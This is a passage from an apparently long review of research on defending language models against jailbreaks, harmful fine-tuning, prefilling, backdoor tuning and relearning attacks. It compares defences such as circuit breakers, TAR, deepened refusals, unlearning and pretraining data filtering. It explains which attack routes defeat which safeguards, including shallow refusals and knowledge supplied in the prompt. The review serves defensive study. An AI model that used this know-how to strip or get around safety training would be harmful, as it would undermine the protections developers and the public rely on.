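| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| Harmful LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
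| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which is surprising given the 100% success against circuit breakers. This may be because StrongREJECT gives vague answers lower scores, or because Hossain and colleagues ran the attack at one fixed setting, since a search would have taken too much compute.

CRL did no better than the undefended model under malicious fine-tuning. Both averaged 0.85, and their worst cases were 0.87 and 0.88. After harmless fine-tuning, CRL averaged 0.26 and the undefended model averaged 0.35, so CRL may help a company that fine-tunes in good faith. However, some of that gap could be because the CRL model was already safer before fine-tuning.

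Hossain and colleagues also retrained CRL themselves. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their version cut the success rate of GCG, an attack CRL was designed to block, from 15% to 5%, a 67% reduction. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the defended models' average scores under malicious attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores.

After malicious tampering, models defended with circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT or CRL refused about 9–13% of harmful requests, and the undefended model refused 10%. The tampering had removed whatever the defences had taught the models about refusing under attack.

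TAR, the only one of the five defences built against fine-tuning, kept a refusal rate of 38% and lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, even before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from failing to answer in the required format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%. The size of TAR's benefit depends on the scorer. A second version of StrongREJECT, which uses a small fine-tuned model as judge, gave an average malicious score of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

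The benchmark measures how harmful a model can become, but not how much work that takes. With 40 tries and up to 1,024 training steps, most attacks get close to the highest score they can reach, so a defence that doubled the work required could look useless. Hossain and colleagues tested this possibility on Booster, which trains a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, and on a variant of TAR. Against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, scores for both defences stayed at 0.82 or above. The researchers did not try the weaker attack on circuit breakers, LAT or ReFAT, which might also slow down a careless attacker.

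Size doesn't seem to help either. In a smaller test with harmful LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

### The same models before and after fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues tested circuit breakers and TAR on the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same jailbreaks before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the results of five fine-tuning attacks, each with ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions.

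| Model | Jailbreak success before fine-tuning | Jailbreak success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Circuit breakers blocked 90% of the jailbreaks but transferred negatively to the attack that added fine-tuning, which succeeded more often with the defence than without it (blocked fraction −0.17). TAR blocked 12% of the attack with fine-tuning but more than doubled the success of jailbreaks without fine-tuning.

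The fine-tuned models were also tested on jailbreak prompts, which circuit breakers had previously handled well. The circuit breakers failed this time, which suggests that fine-tuning removed the defence entirely, even against the prompts it was built for. It is unclear why the protected model ended up worse than the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR and so had an interest in the comparison, but the TamperBench refusal rates also support their result.

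Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured models throughout an attack instead of only at the end. Every 100 steps, they multiplied a model's error rate on biosecurity questions by its average accuracy on three general tests. A high total over 500 steps means that the model kept failing the biosecurity questions while staying accurate on the general tests. An undefended model scored 0.316, compared with 0.321 for LAT, 0.297 for circuit breakers and 0.145 for TAR.

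LAT's lead over the undefended model is far too small to be meaningful, since each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was Llama 3.1 while the defended ones were Llama 3. The questions also test knowledge, which a defence based on refusal isn't designed to remove. TAR's error rate on the biosecurity questions averaged about 92%, higher than the 75% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, which fits the formatting failures in TamperBench.

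However, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that earlier benchmarking by Che and colleagues rated circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant method, and that adding LAT could improve resistance further. Circuit breaking could still fail a 40-trial search, because the methods it outperformed were also weak.

### A weakness that several routes share

A defence has a better chance of transferring if it repairs something that several attacks exploit. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training has such a flaw, because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Split a harmful answer into its first token *h*₁ and the rest. Given a request *x*, the probability of the whole answer is

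*P*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *P*(rest | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model then looks safe, but anything that gets it past the first token brings the harmful answer back.

Several measurements by Qi and colleagues fit this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so a refusing opening was nearly enough by itself to prevent harmful answers. The chat and base models also differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens.

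The flaw would help quite different attacks. Prefilling supplies the opening of the answer directly, and GCG searches for text that makes an agreeable opening likely. Fine-tuning first changes the model's predictions for the opening tokens, because those are the tokens in a harmful example that the model finds least likely, and the gradients there are largest. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

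To make refusals deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the target was an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it began with 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text, then switched to a refusal. They also included harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, and its general quality barely changed. They then tested the fine-tuned model against several attack routes.

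| Attack | Original | Deepened | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 0.93 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 0.92 |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% | 0.50 |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning on an obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning in a backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 0.12 |
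| Harmless fine-tuning on summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 0.91 |

The new examples imitate prefilling, so transfer is measured relative to the defence's effect on prefilling. It is about 0.41 for fine-tuning on harmful examples, 0.13 for the backdoor, and close to 1 for accidental damage from the summarising task. This is the clearest case of a defence against prompts carrying over to fine-tuning, though most harmful fine-tuning still succeeded.

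Some of the protection disappeared when Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice. The backdoor then worked 83.6% of the time on the deepened model and 80.5% on the original. Training on harmful examples still succeeded less often on the deepened model (51.5% against 89.4%). Deepening gave almost no benefit in training on summaries, because the gradual start had already reduced the original model's harmful answers to 3.8%. A control trained on the same refusals without the harmful openings would help separate the effect of depth from that of more safety training.

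A provider that runs the fine-tuning can protect the first tokens much more directly. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by

*w* = 2σ(β × (log *P*(original) − log *P*(new))),

where σ is the logistic function, *P* is the probability that each model gives to the target token, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start the two models agree and *w* is 1. As fine-tuning makes the target more likely than the original model found it, *w* shrinks and the token stops being learned.

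Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9% with a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one afterwards. With a weak constraint on every token, it succeeded 86.2% of the time. A strong constraint on every token reduced the success rate to 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell to 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when only the first five tokens were strongly constrained. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter a great deal in fine-tuning attacks. Like other defences applied during fine-tuning, the constraint can't stop someone who has the weights.

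Later work has pushed refusals deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the safety examples used in training. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. It also improved resistance to prefilling. A test with harmful fine-tuning would show whether the extra depth improves on the 0.38 that Qi and colleagues obtained.

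*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's activations often signal harm long after it has begun to comply. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the activations there. These activations clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew as the answer went on. Activations at the last ordinary token worked much less well. An operator could use this signal to stop an answer at any depth, including after some kinds of fine-tuning, if the signal survives. The classifier that Leong and colleagues read at layers 14 to 16 survived both of their attacks.

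### Is transfer asymmetric?

Protection plausibly carries over more easily from fine-tuning to prompts than the other way, because fine-tuning can change the defence itself, while a prompt leaves it intact. Fine-tuning is therefore a harder test of whether a model will keep refusing. The results only partly support this explanation.

| Defence | Built for | Blocked on its own route | Blocked on another route | Experiment |
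|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Prompts and activation attacks | 0.90 | Fine-tuning: −0.17 | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| Deepened refusals | Prefilling | 0.93 | Fine-tuning: 0.38 | Qi and colleagues |
| ART | Abliteration | 0.34 | Fine-tuning: 0 | Kuo and colleagues |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | 0.12 | Jailbreaks: −1.14 | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | 0.34 | Abliteration: 0.16 | Kuo and colleagues |
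| PATCHER | Fine-tuning | 0.68 | GCG: 0.72 | PATCHER's developers |

Kuo and colleagues' comparison of TAR and ART is the best evidence that protection transfers better in one direction than the other. ReFAT's refusal rate after tampering is consistent with this, but in the experiments by Tamirisa and colleagues, protection didn't transfer in either direction. The case for asymmetry therefore depends heavily on PATCHER, whose figures vary with the fine-tuning attack used to calculate them. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, one LoRA attack at the higher learning rate succeeded 61.0% of the time against PATCHER and 67.5% against ordinary refusal training. The share blocked was only 0.10, well below what PATCHER achieved against most jailbreaks.

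The rows also can't be ranked, because they differ in starting model, attacks and scoring. PATCHER started from a model of 1.5 billion weights with no safety training, while circuit breakers and deepened refusals were added to models that already refused most harmful requests. TamperBench takes the best of 40 attempts and grades the quality of the answers, Tamirisa and colleagues average results over five fixed attacks, and TamperTest counts correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A fairer comparison would apply PATCHER and LAT to the same base model and test both against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The jailbreak results already exist for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the remaining step is to fine-tune the LAT version of that model under the same attacks as PATCHER.

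## Does removing dangerous knowledge close more routes than training a model to refuse?

Removing dangerous knowledge closes more routes than refusal training does, at least when the model never learned it. In the best experiment so far, models pretrained on filtered text withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, but they could still use the same information when it appeared in the prompt. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has, has a much weaker record.

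A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, as Kuo and colleagues' abliteration of SEAM models suggested, so an attacker only needs to get past the refusal. If the knowledge is missing, jailbreaks, steering, weight edits and short fine-tuning runs can't recover it, and the attacker has to find the information and supply it to the model.

Filtering requires developers to choose the forbidden subjects before an expensive pretraining run. Unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it does badly on a "forget set" and still does well on a "retain set". This is far cheaper, but a model that then answers wrongly may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it.

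### Models that never read the material

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered text. For another, they dropped every document containing two or more specialist biology terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version of the filter used a small classifier late in training to let some of the flagged documents back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

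They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

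The main attack fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The comparison models had circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Resists for about 10,000 steps | Fails much earlier | About the same as filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Fails quickly | – |
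| 16 example questions and answers in the prompt | Helps somewhat | Helps more | Resists |
| A passage containing the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtering still works when the weights change but fails when the prompt supplies the facts, while circuit breakers do the reverse. Attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well against filtered models on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version, so the researchers suspect that these attacks gave the models general tricks for choosing between options.

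Ten thousand steps is many more than earlier tests used, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. Its 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the models' pretraining data. The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is getting good data. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect.

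The filtered terms came from the same collection of documents that the attack later used for fine-tuning, so the filter fitted this test unusually well. A developer who has to guess what an attacker will train on would probably do worse. The models were also fairly weak and had no chat training. The experiment is good evidence that missing knowledge is hard to restore, but it does not directly measure the advantage over refusals, because none of the comparison models had ordinary refusal training.

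The researchers also tried to do more than keep the models ignorant by adding false documents about the subject late in pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

The failure with passages is one that Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted. They argue that in-context learning can put back whatever unlearning removes. Let *M* be the original model, *M*′ the model after unlearning, and *x* a question about the forbidden subject. The attacker looks for a context *c* such that

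*M*′(*c* + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still understands "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and ask questions about it. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras.

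The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, which would leave the same model as never training on the material, so it also covers filtering the training data. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and they expect those filters to be imperfect because whether something is harmful depends on context.

They ran no experiments, and the argument matters more when the attacker has to supply less. In the *Deep Ignorance* test, each passage was the abstract of a biology paper, and the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them easily. Someone who already has the right paper gains little from a model that repeats it. The tiger case is more worrying because the user supplies a short definition and the model works out the rest. To test this, researchers would give the filtered models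 some background facts and ask for a conclusion that isn't stated in any of them. They would also need much more capable models, because the danger grows with the ability to reason from general science.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could give trusted biologists a model connected to a database of sensitive papers, and give everyone else the model without the database.

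### Unlearning with a flat loss surface

Most unlearning is easy to reverse. One standard method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains a model to give the forget set a lower probability than the original model did. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied NPO to Zephyr-7B, with the WMDP biology material as the forget set. Accuracy fell to 26%, about chance, but one pass of fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget set brought it back to 63%.

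Their remedy borrows sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Let *L*(forget) be low when the model has forgotten the material, and let δ be a change to the weights θ. The developer solves

min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ ρ of *L*(forget) at θ + δ ] + λ*L*(retain) at θ.

The inner maximum stands for an attacker who makes the most damaging weight change of length ρ or less. Finding it exactly would be slow, but for a small change the loss rises by about δ·*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the forget loss. That is largest when δ points along *g*, which gives

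δ = ρ*g* / |*g*|,

and turns the inner maximum into roughly *L*(forget) + ρ|*g*|. The developer is therefore penalising steepness. On a flat part of the loss surface, an attacker has to move the weights further to undo the forgetting.

Flatness might also help against prompts because, as PATCHER's developers argued, a changed input and a changed weight within a layer both disturb what the later layers receive. Fan and colleagues found a second possible reason. Plain NPO hardly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, the same shallowness that Qi and colleagues found in refusals. The SAM version changed those predictions too. Under automatically generated jailbreak prompts, the SAM version's forgetting did not weaken, while plain NPO's weakened noticeably.

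The table shows accuracy on the biology questions after relearning, so lower is better for the defender.

| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 60% to 63% by the second and third pass | 37% to 41% |

SAM blocked about three-quarters of the recovery from 20 examples but only about a fifth of the recovery from 60, as one would expect from a defence built for small weight changes. The researchers set ρ, the radius of the neighbourhood SAM protects, to 0.01. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate on its first step, so with 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, that step has a length of about 0.8. An attacker can therefore leave the protected neighbourhood almost at once,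 and any further protection depends on the loss surface staying flat well outside it.

### The later collapse

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, made a model forget the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned it on samples of the text. They report that with NPO with SAM, the knowledge the model was supposed to keep suffered a "catastrophic collapse" under this relearning. Before unlearning, the model scored 45.9 out of 100 on the books and 69.4 on the material to be kept.

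| Relearning steps | Books, NPO | Books, NPO with SAM | Kept material, NPO | Kept material, NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 8.7 |
| 75 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 52.9 | 29.0 |
| 100 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 61.3 | 60.7 |

At 50 steps the SAM model appears to have resisted the attack, but it could barely answer the other questions either. By 100 steps it had recovered, and its knowledge of the books matched that of the plain NPO model, though it reproduced less of the books' exact wording (15.6 against 20.6).

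Unlearning also more than halved the model's score on the material it was meant to keep. Fine-tuning on the *forgotten* text then restored most of that score, so the model had probably stopped expressing a whole area of knowledge that was still in its weights.

SAM gave no clear benefit against jailbreaks after Yan and colleagues unlearned the biology material in Llama-2-7B. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time with SAM and 21.9% without it, and prefilling 15 tokens succeeded 32.5% of the time with SAM and 31.9% without it. Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, which smooths the activations as well as the weights, did somewhat better on both attacks (19.6% and 29.3%), but after 100 steps of relearning its score on the books was back to 33.0.

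### Three kinds of robustness

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) benchmarks twelve unlearning methods on the WMDP biology material. It distinguishes relearning, where the attacker fine-tunes on the forgotten subject, from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A method can resist one of these attacks but not the other, even though both change the weights.

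The clearest example is the benchmark's comparison of NPO with representation misdirection (RMU) on Qwen2.5-14B. RMU pushes the model's activations on forbidden text towards a random vector. The figures show accuracy on the biology questions.

| Change after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on sentence comparison | 70% | 35% |
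| Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment | 53% | 36% |
| Relearning | 69% | 79% |
| Quantization | 36% | 29% |

A company that fine-tunes the NPO model on mathematics could accidentally restore most of the removed biology knowledge. RMU avoids this problem but holds up less well than NPO when someone deliberately trains the model on biology. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the test uses mathematics or biology fine-tuning.

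Across the twelve methods, resistance to jailbreaks correlated more closely with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks and relearning both search for the worst case using material from the forgotten subject. The correlation is between methods, so it doesn't establish that hardening a particular model against relearning will also protect it from jailbreaks. The jailbreaks all came from one kind of automated search, and the benchmark doesn't include in-context examples.

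Most methods designed for robustness, including TAR and NPO with SAM, did better than plain methods even against attacks they were not designed to resist. The exception was RMU combined with latent adversarial training. Two of the benchmark's researchers, Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu, also helped develop NPO with SAM, so the less favourable results from other groups deserve some weight.

Part of the apparent robustness comes from damage to the model's general abilities. The NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 72% on MMLU, close to RMU's 76%, but it solved none of the school mathematics problems, while RMU solved 90%. In a published example from Llama-3-8B, the NPO model answered a biology question by repeating a meaningless string. A model in that state can't give useful instructions to a jailbreaker or do useful work for anyone else. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU don't reveal this damage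 because picking a letter takes so little ability.

### RepSelect

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) suggest that unlearning is so easy to reverse because it mostly changes the same representations that a fine-tuning attacker changes. They found that the directions in which activations vary most on the forget set represent common words and broad themes, such as viruses, that also appear in harmless text. Within the directions they analysed, the top 50 accounted for about 34% of the attacker's weight change and 33–41% of the weight change from four standard unlearning methods.

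RepSelect keeps its edit away from those directions. It adds up the weight gradients over the forget set and finds their 512 strongest directions, each with a strength λᵢ. It then multiplies the part of the update along each direction by

(λ(min) / λᵢ)²,

where λ(min) is the smallest of the 512 strengths. The ratio is squared because RepSelect applies the same reduction to the input side and the output side of each weight matrix. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 0.01% of its part of the update. This brought the share in the top 50 down to about 6%.

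To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues stopped each one after it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. The table gives the average probability per token that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to correct answers about hazardous biology.

| Attack | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
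| Fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

NPO with SAM ended at 15.6% after the first fine-tuning attack, slightly worse than plain NPO, but its settings had been tuned for plain NPO. The tight limit on changes to ordinary text could have handicapped the older methods, but none of them got below 11% even when the researchers loosened it thirtyfold. Attackers who knew how RepSelect worked and trained only in the directions it edits recovered less than attackers who used ordinary fine-tuning.

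These are the best results for unlearning across several ways of changing the weights. The evidence on prompts is harder to interpret. With five example questions and answers in the prompt, the RepSelect model answered 0.1% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 51.7% without unlearning. If these were the usual four-option questions, random guessing would get about 25% right, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

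The researchers also tuned the models for this test separately from the ones they fine-tuned, so the results show that the method can be set up to resist either route, but not that a single model can resist both. The examples covered other facts from the same subject, which could help a model recall what it had suppressed but did not give it the answer. The attack Shumailov and colleagues describe therefore remains untested on RepSelect.

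### Behaviour that needs no special knowledge

Sondej and colleagues also tried to remove tendencies, and these came back much more readily than facts. For answers that encourage cruelty to animals, fine-tuning raised the RepSelect model's probability per token from 12.8% to 17.8% in Llama and from 9.0% to 18.3% in Qwen3.5-9B. Llama's 17.8% is only about 13% below the figure for a model with no unlearning. They point out that this reduction compounds over tokens, so a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But making one answer unlikely doesn't rule out the many other ways a model can encourage cruelty.

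Filtering seems to have the same limit. Maini and colleagues trained models on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested models from that project and found that filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning, and that attacks using examples in the prompt still worked. The paper suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove. A tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts and can emerge from almost any large body of text.

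Filtering can still change a model's default behaviour, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment, though their filtered models made some bad choices. Deceit would be especially hard to filter out because it requires knowledge of what is true and what the other person believes, and the ability to write a plausible sentence. Explaining a novel or spotting a fraudulent email requires the same knowledge and skills, so a developer can't remove them, and a prompt, a steering vector or a few thousand training examples can still direct them towards deceit.

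## Can tests on known routes, or a combination of defences, cover an untested route?

Tests on known routes can show a developer that an untested route is probably dangerous, but not that it is safe. Combining defences helps mainly against the attacks their designers anticipated. Other attacks usually still work, though they may take more effort.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of prediction in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods included RMU, TAR and representation rerouting, which is circuit breaking with biology text in place of harmful answers. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published TAR model, for 65 models in total.

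The researchers ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed the prompt: two gradient-guided searches, two gradient-free searches, and a handwritten prefix. Two perturbed the activations. The other four changed the weights: pruning, LoRA training on Wikipedia text, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers. The researchers measured how far each attack raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

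Fine-tuning on biology was the strongest attack and one of the least compute-intensive. It took at most 50 training steps, while GCG, one of the prompt searches, needed at least 5,120 passes through the model. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. A tester could therefore use fine-tuning as a rough upper bound on what prompt attacks can recover. If a short fine-tuning run recovers little, a prompt nobody has thought of yet probably won't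 recover much either.

Fine-tuning does not always give a reliable ceiling on what prompt attacks can achieve, though. Only one of these models, TAR, resisted fine-tuning, and its conversation score was 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that resist fine-tuning. Che and colleagues also repeated the work on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine, but it generally did no better than Cascade, a commercial attack that runs over several turns of conversation. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning but could still use information from a passage in the prompt. At best, fine-tuning sets a ceiling on what prompts can draw out of the weights, but a prompt can also supply information from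 outside them.

### What a few attacks reveal about the others

To see how much the 11 results overlapped, Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. With three scores, the rise in accuracy for model *m* under attack *r* is roughly

*A*(*m*, *r*) ≈ μ(*r*) + *s*₁(*m*)*v*₁(*r*) + *s*₂(*m*)*v*₂(*r*) + *s*₃(*m*)*v*₃(*r*).

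Here μ(*r*) is the attack's average effect across all models, the *s* values belong to the model, and the *v* values belong to the attack. Three scores explained 89% of the variation around the averages. In the repeat with refusal models they explained 96%, but a high figure is easy to reach with only nine models.

The overlap was strongest among the prompt attacks, whose success rates correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks mostly correlated more weakly, both with each other and with prompt attacks. The first component mainly separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology from everything else. Even those two were less similar to each other than prompt attacks were to attacks on activations. Pruning and training on Wikipedia text behaved much like the gradient-free prompt searches.

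A harder test is to predict how well the worst prompt attack will work against a kind of defence that the predictor has never seen. Che and colleagues did this by leaving out one unlearning method at a time and predicting its results from three attacks. The five most accurate sets of three explained between 59% and 82% of the variation, and each contained at least one tampering attack. They picked those sets after seeing the results, so a tester who has to choose in advance should expect to do worse. For most of the tampering attacks, success on the WMDP questions was also a poor predictor of performance on a different set of biology questions from the AI Security Institute.

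### Why correlated attacks don't imply transfer

Representation rerouting shows how much a defence's strength can differ between routes. It cut accuracy on the biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 0.28, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. About 95% of the original drop remained after the prompt attack, and 9% after the tampering attack.

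This is compatible with the 89% figure because the analysis subtracts each attack's average, μ(*r*), before looking for patterns. In an invented example, prompts recover 2, 4, 6 and 8 points of accuracy on four models, while fine-tuning recovers 32, 34, 36 and 38. The correlation is perfect, yet fine-tuning still recovers 32 points on the best-defended model. The failure to transfer is in μ(*r*), which does not affect the correlation. Someone with both sets of results for older models could predict the 32 from the 2, but a developer who has run only prompt attacks sees just the 2 and may well release the model.

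An individual defence can also differ greatly from the general pattern. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the typical prediction error is 60% of the original spread. RMU did worse than representation rerouting against the best prompt attack (0.34 against 0.28) but better against the best tampering attack (0.57 against 0.66), so a developer who chose between them on prompt tests alone would pick representation rerouting, which is weaker against tampering. Circuit breaking came first in this benchmark on a score for forgetting biology without losing general ability, taken before any attack. *Deep Ignorance* incorrectly cites the benchmark as rating circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant method.

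The choice of models matters too. Most of the 65 are snapshots of eight training runs, so part of the shared variation may reflect how far each run had got. Che and colleagues also weighted the models by the same score for forgetting without damage. TAR's best version scored 0.09 and representation rerouting's scored 0.96, so TAR, the one method that resisted fine-tuning, had almost no influence on the components.

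### Training on the attacks already known

Training a model on past attacks does not necessarily protect it against future ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Three of the 12, including circuit breakers, train the model on known attacks, and all three failed.

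Nasr and colleagues point out that research on image classifiers had already found that training on a fixed collection of altered pictures didn't generalise. Searching for a new attack on the current network at every step of training did work, but it protected only against the kind of attack the search covered. PATCHER may be a partial exception, because it trains models against simulated fine-tuning attacks in this way and also made them harder to jailbreak.

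All of those attacks came through the prompt, so the defences failed even though the route stayed the same. More recently, *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested how far protection extends within that route. Fine-tuning on four families of text attack cut the success rate from 33.4% to 3.4% for unseen attacks that also insert sentences, but only from 25.4% to 20.2% for unseen attacks that use odd characters or flood the input. Poor transfer may not fully explain the smaller drop, because some attacks are hard to train away even when the developer knows about them. Training directly on character noise lowered that attack's success rate by only 5.8 percentage points.

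Training on more varied attacks helps. *CHASE* (2026) compared two defenders that differed only in their training attacks. The one trained on a single family cut attack success by 28.6% on average, and the one trained on a broader set cut it by 43.2%. Letting the attacks evolve during training also seems to help. Two sets of unseen adaptive attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time against *CoDeL* (2026), which trains this way, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the strongest alternative. But both sets build on the same simulated environment as the training, so they don't test the defence under very different conditions.

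The problem remains unsolved for the strongest current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. A developer who stopped testing at 150 queries would have overestimated the model's resistance even to a well-known attack route.

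### Training against several attacks at once

If protection doesn't spread by itself, the developer can train against every known attack together. Kang and colleagues had shown that training an image classifier against one kind of alteration can weaken it against others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether training on several kinds avoids this. For each picture *x*, they made an altered version *A*ᵢ(*x*) with each of *n* attacks, and then minimised either the average error,

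(1/*n*) × Σᵢ *L*(*A*ᵢ(*x*)),

or the worst one,

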